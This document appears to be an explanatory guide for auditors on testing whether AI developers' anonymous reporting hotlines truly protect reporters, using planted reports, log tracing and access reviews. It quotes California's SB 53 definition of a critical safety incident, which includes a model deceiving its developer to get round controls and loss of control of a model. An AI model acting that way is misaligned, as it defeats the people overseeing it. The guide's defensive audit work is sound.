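# How auditors can test whether an AI developer's anonymous reporting channel is anonymous

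## What do AI developers promise about anonymous reporting?

A reporting channel is a way for people who work for an organisation to tell it that something is wrong, such as a broken law, an unsafe product or a bullying manager. The simplest channels are talking to a manager or writing to an email address. A company that wants staff to be able to report concerns without giving a name usually adds a hotline, which is a phone number or web form, and often pays an outside firm (the vendor) to run it. When an employee (the reporter) files a concern, the report goes into a case file, and an investigator reads it and may exchange questions and answers with the reporter for months. The channel includes every step from the link the employee clicks to the last reply, and the reporter's identity can leak at any of them.

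Companies that develop advanced AI models also run anonymous reporting channels, which take reports about model safety as well as fraud or harassment. Some of these companies let staff leave out their names and also state that the company cannot work out who filed an anonymous report. An auditor can check that claim, but first has to establish which tool it covers, which people it applies to, and what they supposedly cannot do.

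A worried researcher might understandably prefer to report anonymously. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which the three dispute. Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies, and writes as a campaigner. There is no sign in this episode that anyone had used an anonymous channel or that OpenAI had unmasked anyone.

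Figures from outside AI also suggest that people who report internally risk retaliation, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US securities regulator involved people who had first reported inside their company. According to the same piece, 75% of the regulator's successful cases in 2021 also began with an internal report. Since most people report internally first, most of those who face retaliation will have done so too.

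### Anonymity and confidentiality

Company policies tend to confuse anonymity with confidentiality, and an auditor has to keep them separate. A report is anonymous if nobody on the receiving side can tell who filed it. It is confidential if somebody knows or could learn who filed it and has a duty not to tell. A confidential reporter relies on other people's discretion, possibly for years and possibly while an angry executive is asking questions, whereas an anonymous reporter relies on the recipients having no identifying information. An auditor therefore tests confidentiality by examining what people do with a reporter's name, and anonymity by trying to find the name.

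Leaving the name off a form does not make a report anonymous. Computers and phone systems attach identifiers, which are data that point to a person or device: an account, a network address, a phone number. They also keep logs, automatic records of who did what and when. And the content of a report narrows things down by itself, since only so many people could have known what it describes. The people who, on the evidence available, could have filed a given report make up its anonymity set. Linkage means joining two records, each harmless alone, so that together they point to the reporter. An invented example:

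- Report: filed on Tuesday at 21:14, about a meeting that six people attended.
- Network log: on Tuesday at 21:02, one of those six opened the hotline's web page.

The report alone leaves an anonymity set of six. The log alone proves next to nothing, because people open hotline pages out of curiosity, or because a training course told them to. Side by side, the two leave one likely person, although nobody broke into anything and the reporter never gave a name. (It may of course be the wrong person, which is no comfort to whoever gets the blame.)

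### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI (2026) makes the most detailed public promise in its *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 12, 2026. The policy covers employees, interns, agents and the extended workforce, and it allows reports of safety concerns as well as misconduct through the company's hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024 on its web page about the policy, which still carried the January version in July 2026.

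OpenAI's central promise about anonymity is that if someone reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, the company has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata are data about a report other than its content, such as the time of filing or the network address it came from. Investigators may use the Integrity Line to ask the reporter for more information or a meeting, and the reporter is free to decline.

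OpenAI uses softer wording in the same document's passage on how it handles safety concerns, where it tells staff that "we will respect your request for anonymity". A company can choose whether to respect that request only if it has some way of identifying the reporter, so this sentence reads more like a promise of confidentiality than of anonymity. It may just be loosely drafted, but an auditor should still ask which of the two sentences the company is prepared to defend.

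OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) barred staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, but the 2026 version has no such rule. The rule was redundant if OpenAI really cannot identify anonymous reporters, as it claims, but its removal leaves them less protected if there is any way to identify them. The 2026 version lists misuse of personnel data as misconduct, which might cover an attempt to identify a reporter, but the reporter would have to argue that it does.

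The number of people who read a report also matters, because any of them might recognise its author. At OpenAI, the Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and tracks each concern. It reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts and can escalate them to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. A credible allegation of misconduct goes to an investigator from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, who often works with HR and reports the findings to a manager. OpenAI limits this process to people with a need to know, a confidentiality measure that would make sense even if the reports weren't anonymous.

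The policy's country appendix also covers confidentiality. In the European Union, OpenAI promises not to disclose a reporter's identity beyond authorised personnel without consent, unless the law requires it. The promise also covers information from which someone could deduce the identity, directly or indirectly, which is the closest the policy comes to recognising linkage. In Korea, the company may need to confirm who is reporting workplace or sexual harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates it may have to give a reporter's identity to the authorities. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the consent rule appears only in the EU appendix, so staff elsewhere cannot tell whether anything similar protects them.

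Anthropic states in its *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, that it "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter" who uses its hotline anonymously. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, contains Anthropic's published commitments on managing the risks of its models. AIWI explains that the noncompliance policy covers only suspected breaches of those commitments, and that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not made public. The hotline runs on a tool from the vendor NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025, or to the company's president if they concern that officer.

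The promise of anonymity covers only reports made through the designated channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for sharing concerns, and a channel for reporting potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The page describes only the last as anonymous. An employee who raises a problem in the forum, gets no answer, and then reports it through the anonymous channel is promised anonymity but probably won't have it, because the forum post could identify them.

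Anthropic has also committed to checking compliance with the policy, by methods that include "both internal and external reviews". AIWI calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to publicly commit to monitoring its whistleblowing system, but says it knows nothing about what the company measures or how. The commitment to external reviews could at least provide a basis for an outside test of anonymity.

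For other developers the public record is thinner. In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. What exists for two of them is a set of answers to a 2025 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. One question asked each company to pick the description that best fitted its provisions on anonymity and confidentiality:

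| Company | Answer on anonymous reporting, 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed, with technical protections, plus confidentiality commitments for reporters who give their name |
| Anthropic | The same answer as OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Allowed, with specific technical measures to protect identity |
| xAI | Allowed, but the policy specifies no technical measures |

The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions.

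These are the companies' own answers to multiple-choice questions, and the choices are coarse. The Future of Life Institute gave an anonymous hotline and an encrypted system as examples of a technical measure, so a company could tick the box for having a hotline it calls anonymous, without showing that it is. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a report in transit, but it does not stop the recipient from learning where the report came from. xAI gave the least flattering and possibly the most informative answer. When the survey asked to whom staff could report, xAI named the legal department, HR, managers and public authorities. It did not select an external third party, though OpenAI did. It is hard to see how an employee could stay anonymous while reporting to a manager.

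In September 2026, OpenAI added another route that staff could easily confuse with the Integrity Line. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unintended model behavior. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams, who put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can escalate to senior leadership.

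Nothing in Fried and Sabin's account suggests an anonymous option, and the escalation step more or less rules one out, since the people who overruled the employee know who it was. Employees can still raise the same concerns through the Integrity Line, but if someone has already flagged a case under their own name, the anonymity set for any later report about it is smaller, quite possibly just that person.

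### What California requires

California law now requires the largest AI developers to provide some form of anonymous reporting channel. The requirement comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on September 29, 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Under the provisions it added to the state's Labor Code, a large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules.

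The developer must also update the reporter monthly on the state of its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

Both duties make anonymity harder to protect. To send monthly updates, the developer needs a way to keep reaching a person it cannot identify, so a one-way channel such as an unsigned letter is not enough. The reporter has to keep coming back to read the messages, and each visit leaves new traces. The quarterly reports put the substance of the disclosure in front of the most powerful people in the company, some of whom may know the reporter's work well.

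AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with these rules and found no explicit commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports. In the policy's section on misconduct, OpenAI promises an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has concluded. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may well do more in practice than it has written down.

Under the Act, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions on January 26, 2026. That count is probably out of date, because training runs and revenues have grown so fast.

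A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The California Legislature defines those incidents as four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes injury, death or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
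- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading control.

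It is unclear how many employees that covers. The Institute for Law & AI describes two possible readings. The broad one includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, because protecting the model weights addresses the risk of their theft. The narrow one includes only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them. Contractors are not covered, even though AI companies often use them for safety testing; a California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, writes that consultants and external auditors are also excluded.

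Who may use a reporting channel affects how anonymous it is. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and the Act covers 40 of them. Limiting the channel to covered employees shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent a report, from 3,000 to 40 before anyone has read the report. The Institute for Law & AI says that companies can probably identify internal reporters, more easily if they keep other staff out of the channel, and that the Act does not explicitly bar them from trying. OpenAI's policy does well on this point because, as AIWI notes, it does not restrict which employees may use the anonymous channel for concerns under the Act.

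The Act does not define "anonymous," though its whistleblower chapter opens with definitions of catastrophic risk, covered employee, critical safety incident and several other terms. The chapter also sets no test for anonymity and assigns no one to check it. It does not explain "reasonable" either, and the Institute for Law & AI observes that a process run by the company's own lawyers, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report, could discourage people from using it. Luskin adds that the Act barely deals with confidentiality for employees, so they have no clear fallback if anonymity fails.

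On the most lenient reading, a web form with an optional name field would satisfy the Act. One could argue more strictly that a process is not reasonable if the developer can identify reporters whenever it wants, but the Act leaves that question open to later legal dispute. An earlier version of the bill, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The enacted law has no such requirement. Those audits would not necessarily have covered the reporting channel, but an auditor would at least have been working with the developer.

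The Institute for Law & AI noted that a covered employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to believe the report to claim the Act's protection against retaliation. Someone who is sincere but cannot meet the higher standard may use the channel properly and, if the anonymity fails, have no claim for retaliation under that provision, so anonymity is most of their protection. Penalties do not make up for this gap. The Institute put the maximum fine for breaking California's whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaching the Act's transparency duties.

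### Four statements an auditor can test

Since the law supplies no test, an auditor has to build one from the companies' own statements. OpenAI's sentence about metadata is a useful example because it leaves a lot open. The policy defines "we" as OpenAI and its subsidiaries, so the sentence doesn't cover what the vendor's staff can see. "The metadata" might mean only what the hotline records, or might include what OpenAI's own network records when an employee visits the hotline. "No way" might mean that the data do not exist, that the software hides them, or that the contract forbids the vendor to hand them over, and these would protect an employee to very different degrees.

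What a reporter presumably hopes the sentence means comes down to four statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

*The hotline collects no identifier.* This promise means that when someone files anonymously, neither the web form nor the phone line stores a network address, phone number, device fingerprint or anything else that could identify them. The promise is false if either one stores even a single network address.

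*Nobody at the company can obtain an identifier from the vendor.* This matters if the hotline stores identifiers, even for a few days to fend off attacks. The company must then have no administrator setting, support request or contract clause that would let it get them. A vendor's security certificate may or may not cover this.

*Nobody can link the company's logs to a report.* This promise can fail even if the vendor does everything right, because the employer holds the evidence in logs from the work laptop, the office network and the internal short link to the hotline.

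*The text does not reveal the author.* A report with no technical trace can still narrow down who wrote it if it describes an experiment that only two people ran.

Each statement also needs to specify who might try to identify the reporter, because "cannot identify" means little without that. The four kinds of people who matter most are the investigator who handles the case, the IT administrator who can search the company's systems, the executive who can give orders to both, and the vendor's employee who keeps the hotline running.

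| Statement | Investigator | IT administrator | Executive | Vendor employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotline collects no identifier | Must find none in the case file | Must find none in any hotline settings or exports the company controls | Must gain nothing by asking the other three | Hardest test: may see the raw stored data |
| Nobody at the company can obtain one from the vendor | Must get nothing from the vendor's support desk | Must be unable to switch on extra data collection | Hardest test: can invoke the contract or send lawyers | Must be unable to hand data over, or at least have to refuse |
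| Nobody can link company logs to a report | Knows when the report arrived | Hardest test: can search the logs | Can order the two to compare notes | Small risk: normally sees no company logs |
| The text does not reveal the author | Hardest test, along with any expert who reads the case | Matters only if able to open the case file | May know the author's work and opinions | Small risk: does not know the staff |

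The roles in separate columns can overlap in real companies. Under the arrangement AIWI described, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the first to receive a report and is also a senior figure in the company, so the investigator and the executive may be the same person. At OpenAI, the Security team is among those that can lead a misconduct investigation, and a security team is usually the part of a company best able to search its logs. An auditor who tests each role separately would miss what people could do with two roles combined.

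The two companies' promises also differ in scope. OpenAI's promise concerns metadata, so it would still be true if an investigator recognised a reporter by a turn of phrase. Anthropic says it cannot unmask any reporter who uses the hotline anonymously, and doesn't limit this to metadata. Taken literally, its statement also rules out recognition from the text, which depends largely on what the reporter writes and which no hotline software can prevent.

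## What traces does a report leave on its way to an investigator?

An auditor needs to know which records exist to judge whether a hotline collects identifiers or whether the company's own logs could identify a reporter. A way to find out is data-flow tracing, in which the auditor follows a report through every system that handles it, from the link the reporter clicks to the summary the board reads, and notes what each system stored, who holds the record and how long they keep it.

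Part of an anonymity test is ordinary compliance practice. The US Justice Department's September 2024 guidance for prosecutors on corporate compliance programs includes the question of whether a company periodically tests its hotline's effectiveness, for example by tracking a report from start to finish. An auditor testing anonymity follows the same path but looks for data about the sender.

The work has five steps:

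1. List every system a report passes through, using contracts, network diagrams and conversations with Compliance, IT and the vendor.
2. File planted reports by each route: the web form on a work laptop, the web form on a private phone, and the telephone. Note the exact time, device, account and network each time.
3. Search every system on the list for those details, and for a distinctive phrase from the report.
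4. If a copy turns up in a system that nobody listed, add that system and search again.
5. Repeat the searches once the stated retention periods have run out, to see whether the records have gone.

If a search of the logs finds no visit to the hotline, that means little unless the search would have found a visit that was recorded. So whoever files the report should also visit an ordinary website a few minutes earlier. If the search finds neither visit, the auditor is probably looking in the wrong log or looking too early, since companies often copy logs to a central store with a delay. If it finds only the visit to the ordinary website, that is decent evidence that this particular log doesn't record visits to the hotline.

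### What Italian inspectors found

An employer's network can record visits to its whistleblowing application. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, fined two employers outside the AI industry whose networks did this. It acted under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

On June 10, 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the company that runs Bologna airport €40,000 and aiComply, which supplied its reporting application, €20,000. MLex covered the decisions that August in *Bologna airport, data processor aiComply get Italian GDPR fines* (2021). People could use the application without giving a name. But according to *Italian data protection supervisory authority*, a blog post by Hintbox, which sells hotline software, the airport's firewall (which filters traffic between its network and the internet) logged visits to the application from work computers and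 from personal devices connected to the network. The airport kept these logs for 90 days. They included each device's network address and, because the firewall was connected to Active Directory (Microsoft's directory of staff accounts), the username.

The airport had the names of employees who had opened the whistleblowing page from its network in the previous three months.

According to *Aeroporto Guglielmo Marconi di Bologna S.p.a*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, the application used a connection without the usual web encryption and did not encrypt reporters' identification data, their reports or their attachments. The airport had also skipped the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data an organisation handles.

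According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the airport argued that the data were of "little use" to third parties and that an attack was extremely unlikely. It also said that it had handled too few reports to justify an assessment and that the cost would have been out of proportion. The authority rejected these arguments and held that an employer stays responsible for security when a supplier runs the software. The airport seems to have been thinking about outsiders, but a reporter has more to fear from people inside the company, who would find the data very useful.

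Hintbox concludes that whistleblowing systems must not store log files, and advertises that its product stores no network addresses. Keeping such data out of the whistleblowing system would not have solved the problem in Bologna, because the usernames came from the employer's firewall.

In the second case, the authority fined Perugia's public hospital and its software supplier, ISWEB, €40,000 each on April 7, 2022, after a series of inspections of whistleblowing systems, particularly those that Italian employers used most. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) republished the Italian authority's summary. Firewall logs also recorded connections to the application in this case, so the hospital could trace its users, including potential whistleblowers. The application was based on open-source software, and Enforcement Tracker's *Azienda ospedaliera di Perugia* attributes the fault to badly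 configured systems through which people reached it.

The hospital had not told employees how it would process their data, had done no impact assessment, and had left the application out of its register of data processing. When the manager who could open the application handed the job to a successor, the hospital also mishandled that manager's login credentials. Auditors can easily overlook handovers, because a former manager whose password still works will not appear on a list of authorised readers.

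Both suppliers had also brought in other companies without telling the customer. aiComply had no proper contract with two firms that processed data on its behalf, according to Enforcement Tracker's *aiComply S.r.l*. Enforcement Tracker's *ISWEB S.p.A* reports that ISWEB used an outside hosting provider and gave it no specific instructions about the data. Neither the airport nor the hospital could have identified every company involved in its own channel. An auditor therefore needs the subcontractor list from the vendor, and should not assume that it is complete.

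None of these accounts describes anyone using the logs to unmask a reporter. The Perugia hospital's system held no reports when the inspectors arrived, according to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2022). The authority still fined the hospital for building a system that made identification possible. A company that claims to have "no way" to identify reporters should be held to the same standard. Auditors can test this without real reports, so a good time to run a trace is before a channel opens, when no real reporter can get hurt.

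The law firm CMS lists whistleblowing platforms among the main targets of the authority's inspections in the second half of 2025, but gives no results. In October 2025 the authority reviewed draft guidelines on internal reporting channels from Italy's anti-corruption agency. Garante Privacy's *Parere sugli schemi di “Linee guida in materia di whistleblowing”* (2025) notes that the draft favours software platforms, which can encrypt stored reports and let the recipient talk to the reporter in confidence. The employer must carry out the impact assessment itself, but may use the vendor's documentation.

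These duties come from European law, and most staff of American AI developers work outside Europe. But OpenAI promises in its policy to follow the GDPR when it handles personal data in EU whistleblower reports, so an auditor there can ask to see the impact assessment. If the assessment covers the vendor's form but not the company's own network, the auditor can start by examining the network.

### Planted reports

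Auditors should use planted reports to test whether the logs identify a reporter, and never last month's real ones, even though those would be easier to use. Tracing a real report successfully would reveal the reporter's name to the auditor and to anyone who reads the working papers. That is the harm the channel is supposed to prevent, and the auditor cannot undo it. The name would also remain a guess, since only the reporter could confirm it. With a planted report, the auditor knows the author from the start and can tell whether a guess is right. An auditor could ask a real reporter for permission through the channel, but the request would put pressure on someone who is already nervous, and the answer would leave another trace.

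Searching for planted reports can also expose real reporters. If the auditor asks for every visit to the hotline on a certain day, the results will include the planted visit but may also include a real reporter's. The query should instead name the test account and device and return only their records. The auditor should agree on the exact wording in advance with the person who will run the query, because the results of a careless one could remain on someone's computer long after the audit.

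An outside auditor who files a test report from an outside laptop won't learn what the company records about staff. The company could create a fictional employee with a standard laptop, but monitoring software may flag a new account with no colleagues or history as unusual. Staff volunteers make the test more realistic, but they need to consent in writing and be free to drop out.

Volunteers who file planted reports also need protection from the company's own rules. Under OpenAI's policy, reporters who raise a concern they know to be false are acting in bad faith and lose protection against retaliation. Because planted reports are deliberately false, each volunteer should hold a signed letter stating that the company asked for the report and will not punish its author. Someone senior to the people under test has to sign it, such as the chair of the board's audit committee. The head of Compliance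 is a poor choice if Compliance runs the hotline.

As few people as possible should know the details:

- The person who authorises the test knows the period in which it will happen and holds a sealed copy of each text.
- One contact in the legal department can reach the auditor at any hour and stop the test if someone is about to overreact.
- A manager at the vendor agrees to the test, since the contract may forbid it, but the people who answer the phones do not know.
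- Investigators know that auditors sometimes test the channel, but not when.
- The administrators who will search the logs learn of the test only after the report has gone through.

The test report should be believable and rather dull. It might describe a missing sign-off on an internal evaluation, with no real person accused and no emergency. A fake warning that someone is stealing a model's weights could lead the company to lock accounts or call the police, and would test its crisis response more than its hotline. The report cannot be visibly labeled as a test, or the handlers will treat it differently. The sealed copy, with the filing time, later proves that it was a test. The auditor also includes an unusual but natural phrase, such as the name of a made-up checklist, then searches for it in email, chat and shared documents to find copies of the report.

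Before submitting a test report, the auditor has to decide when to withdraw it. A sensible limit is before an investigator interviews anyone or restricts anyone's access. The auditor then tells the handlers, who close the case as a test and remove it from the statistics. Otherwise, at a company covered by California's law, an invented incident could end up in the quarterly report to officers and directors. To test how board summaries are written, the auditor can tell the people who write them that the case is planted, then ask them to draft a summary of it without sending it.

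An investigator who knows that some reports are planted may take a real one less seriously, and a reporter who hears about the tests may worry about this. If a report concerns AI safety, a day's delay while staff wonder whether it is a test could matter a lot. Companies can limit the damage by running few tests and requiring staff to treat every report as real until the auditor withdraws it.

### Following an internal short link

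A report may leave its first trace before the reporter writes anything. Companies often use internal short links, which are memorable names that work on the company's network or devices and redirect the browser to a longer address. OpenAI's policy file contains one, "go/integrity", on the same page as the promise about metadata. Other links in the file go directly to the hotline's public address.

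In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee described how they would reach the company's reporting form under an earlier version of the arrangements. They had forgotten the name of the short link, so they searched the links beginning with "rsp-", found the right one and added a few alternative names for it. The link opened a policy document, which linked to the outside reporting platform. The platform's address was public, so a reporter could also use it from a private device or after leaving the company.

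Neither example shows that OpenAI or Anthropic records who follows these links. But a reporter who takes this route goes through company systems before reaching the vendor, and an auditor can check each of them:

- The company's name server, which looks up the network address behind a web name, may record which device asked for the hotline's site and when.
- If the short-link tool requires a login, the sign-in system may record the account.
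- The short-link tool may store every click with a username, or only a running total, or nothing.
- If the link opens a policy document, the document store may keep a list of viewers.

The auditor first reads the settings of each system and asks its administrator to show what the logs contain. A volunteer then follows the hotline link at, say, 10:07 and an unrelated short link at 10:12, and the administrator searches for both. The auditor also checks whether the tool sends copies of its log to a central store, because deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. A tool that keeps only totals is much safer, but if the count goes from 41 to 42 between Monday evening and Tuesday morning, anyone who can see it knows roughly when the visit took place.

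A named log entry would not prove that someone filed a report, because the Anthropic employee clicked through to the text box and then stopped. Still, the company can easily avoid most of the problem by printing the hotline's public web address in the policy and on posters, so that nobody needs the short link.

### From the reporter's device to the vendor

On a work laptop, ordinary web encryption prevents the company's network equipment from reading what the reporter types, but it usually doesn't hide which site the laptop contacted. If the hotline has its own web address, the company can still record the visit. Some employers also decrypt web traffic to inspect it, and monitoring software on the laptop may record pages, files or screenshots whether or not the traffic is encrypted. The auditor has to check the settings for both decryption and monitoring.

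Employers often have a security reason for keeping such records. Garante Privacy's *Newsletter N. 478 del 22 giugno 2021* (2021) describes how the municipality of Bolzano kept its employees' browsing data for a month and produced reports from it, citing network security. An AI developer that fears the theft of its model weights has a stronger reason than most employers to monitor its network closely, and its security team may well object to exempting hotline traffic.

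Attachments make this worse. OpenAI's policy lists the exfiltration of internal information as misconduct, and software that looks for exfiltration could easily react to an employee uploading an internal document to an outside website. The alert would carry the employee's name and would probably go to the security team. So at least one planted report from a work laptop should include a harmless attachment. (The auditor should warn the legal contact first, or the volunteer may have an unpleasant afternoon.)

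A volunteer should file two test reports from a private phone, one over the office Wi-Fi and one over a mobile connection, because a company's firewall can log personal devices on its network, as Bologna airport's did. If only the Wi-Fi report leaves a trace, the company can tell staff to use a mobile connection when they report. Phones with company-installed management software need a separate test.

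Telephone reports leave different records from written ones. A call from a company mobile may appear on an itemised bill, and the office phone system may keep a list of numbers dialled from desk phones. The operator of a toll-free line may receive the caller's number even if the caller has withheld it. The vendor may record the call, which captures the reporter's voice, or have someone type it up. OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts both oral and written reports, so an auditor there would have to test both.

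The auditor can see part of the vendor form's data flow without anyone's help, because any modern browser can list the addresses a page contacts while it loads. If the form loads a font, visitor counter or CAPTCHA from another company, that company also receives the visitor's IP address. The auditor compares these addresses with the vendor's list of subcontractors, then asks the vendor for everything it holds on the planted report, including fields the customer never sees.

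OpenAI asks members of its extended workforce to raise a concern with their own employer first if it doesn't involve OpenAI's employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A contractor who follows this rule leaves a record with their employer, and the Integrity Line's promise of anonymity doesn't apply there.

### From the notification to the board

When a report arrives, the hotline typically emails the people who handle cases. The email may quote the report, and even if it doesn't, its timestamp shows roughly when the report was filed. Copies remain in several mailboxes, on phones and in backups, and the mail system keeps its own logs. Garante Privacy's *Programmi e servizi informatici di gestione della posta elettronica nel contesto lavorativo* (2024) warns that workplace email services may collect data about all staff's messages by default and keep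 it for a long time. In *New whistleblowing guidelines reviewed by the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2025), the lawyer Erboli lists the risks of email among the main issues in the authority's 2025 opinion.

A hotline could obscure when a report was filed by sending all notifications once a day. This would do no harm for most workplace complaints, but it could delay an urgent warning about a model by most of a day. A better compromise may be to send the alert immediately, without the filing time or the report's text.

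The case system stores the report with its attachments, category, language and exact times. It may also record everyone who opened the file, and this is one of the few logs that protect the reporter. The auditor opens the planted case as an ordinary investigator would, exports it in every available format and looks for fields that appear only in the export. The auditor also checks the attachments closely, since an office document's properties often include its author's name.

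Investigators also leave traces when they keep notes, message colleagues and ask teams for documents. If an investigator asks a team for all its files on one experiment, the team learns that someone has raised a concern about it. The auditor can find digital copies of the report's wording by searching for its distinctive phrase, but has to ask people about paraphrases, paper notes and conversations.

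Reporters return to the hotline to read each reply. Anthropic's platform, as the employee described it, issued a random password with which the reporter could log in later to read and send messages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, in addition to its 30-day update. For some kinds of concern, such as harassment or retaliation, it may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. If OpenAI closes such a case on day 30 and later checks in, a reporter who reads every message will have visited the hotline at least four times over about 60 to 75 days, not counting visits to answer the investigator's questions. A network that kept its logs as long as Bologna airport did would still have records of all four visits at the end. California's monthly updates would add more visits. The planted report should therefore include at least one exchange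 of messages, with the volunteer logging in from the same device each time.

The last records are the summaries written for senior people, such as the quarterly reports California requires. OpenAI may also notify its board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct allegations. A summary leaves out most of the detail but may keep the date and the team, and copies can reach assistants, outside lawyers and the directors' own email accounts. To find out who received a summary, the auditor needs a distribution list more than a log search.

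### How long the records last

The auditor puts the results in a table with one row per stage. The example below lists records that a trace might find and, where figures are available, how long Italian organisations keep them. These periods are not estimates for AI developers, so the auditor would have to fill in the developer's own.

| Stage | Record created | Holder | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
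| Finding the link | Clicks, logins, document views | Company IT | Set in each tool; check the central log store too |
| Company network and device | Visit to the hotline, device, possibly username, uploads | Company IT and Security | 90 days at Bologna airport; one month in Bolzano |
| Vendor's form or phone line | Filing time, possibly network address, phone number or recording | Vendor and its subcontractors | Set by the contract and the vendor's systems |
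| Notification email | Time of arrival, recipients, possibly part of the text | Company or its email provider | 90 days for the email logs of one Italian region; messages may last longer |
| Case system | Report, attachments, exact times, history of access | Vendor and Compliance | At most five years after the outcome under Italian law |
| Investigator's notes | Interview notes, document requests, chat messages | Investigator, HR, Security | Depends on where the investigator keeps them |
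| Replies to the reporter | Logins and message times; new network entries if the reporter uses a work device | Vendor and company IT | Messages last as long as the case file; network entries follow the firewall's setting |
| Summaries for the board | Short account, possibly with date and team | Company secretary and directors | Company's rule for board papers |

The figure for email comes from an April 2025 decision. According to Garante Privacy (2025), the region said that its technology provider kept the logs for 90 days for technical support and that no employee had access to them. An auditor would want to verify this, since it is an employer's description of its own system.

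A company may not follow its written retention rules. Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) describes a company whose rules required it to close a departing employee's email account and delete the messages. It instead kept the account open so that forensic analysts could look for evidence that the person had broken a non-compete agreement. The analysts extracted very old messages, and someone at the company kept reading new ones as they arrived. Garante Privacy fined the company €40,000. The case did not involve whistleblowing, but a reporter who relied on that company's deletion rule would have been misled.

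The auditor should ask each administrator for the date of the oldest surviving record, but not the names in it, and compare that date with the company's deletion rule. The auditor should run the same check on backups and on records kept under legal holds, which are orders to stop deleting records because of a lawsuit or investigation. An AI developer in constant litigation may have legal holds in force for years. Actually deleting firewall logs after 30 days protects a reporter far better than promising never to look at them.

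## Who can see identifiers and logs?

Tracing a report shows which records exist, but a record endangers the reporter only if someone who might want the reporter's name can read it. Auditors use an access review to find out who can. They list everyone who can open a system, ask what each person needs for their job, and check what the system actually shows them. They then compare that access with the principle of least privilege, under which people should have only the access their assigned tasks require.

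The review has to cover the systems that hold reports, such as the case system and the mailbox that receives notifications. It also has to cover company logs that could help identify a reporter, as the firewall logs at Bologna airport could.

### From the permission list to a test login

The permission list in the hotline software would show an auditor who can read reports. If asked, the company will probably produce a policy instead, which is a poor guide to who has access. Official descriptions also don't always agree with each other. OpenAI's policy lists Security Legal among the teams that typically investigate misconduct, while OpenAI's announcement of the same policy lists Legal. The difference may not matter, or it may mean that several dozen more lawyers can open the files.

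The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the usual steps of an access review in its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026). Adapted to a hotline, they look like this:

1. Sit with an administrator while they export the list of accounts and permissions from each system. Compare the number of accounts in the export with the number on the administrator's screen, since an export can leave some out.
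2. Replace every group with the names of its members. The case system may admit a group called "Compliance", which contains a second group, which contains a lawyer who changed jobs in 2024.
3. Write down what each person's task requires and mark any access beyond that.
4. Compare the names with HR's list of people who have left or changed teams.
5. Log in as several kinds of user and try to open a planted report.

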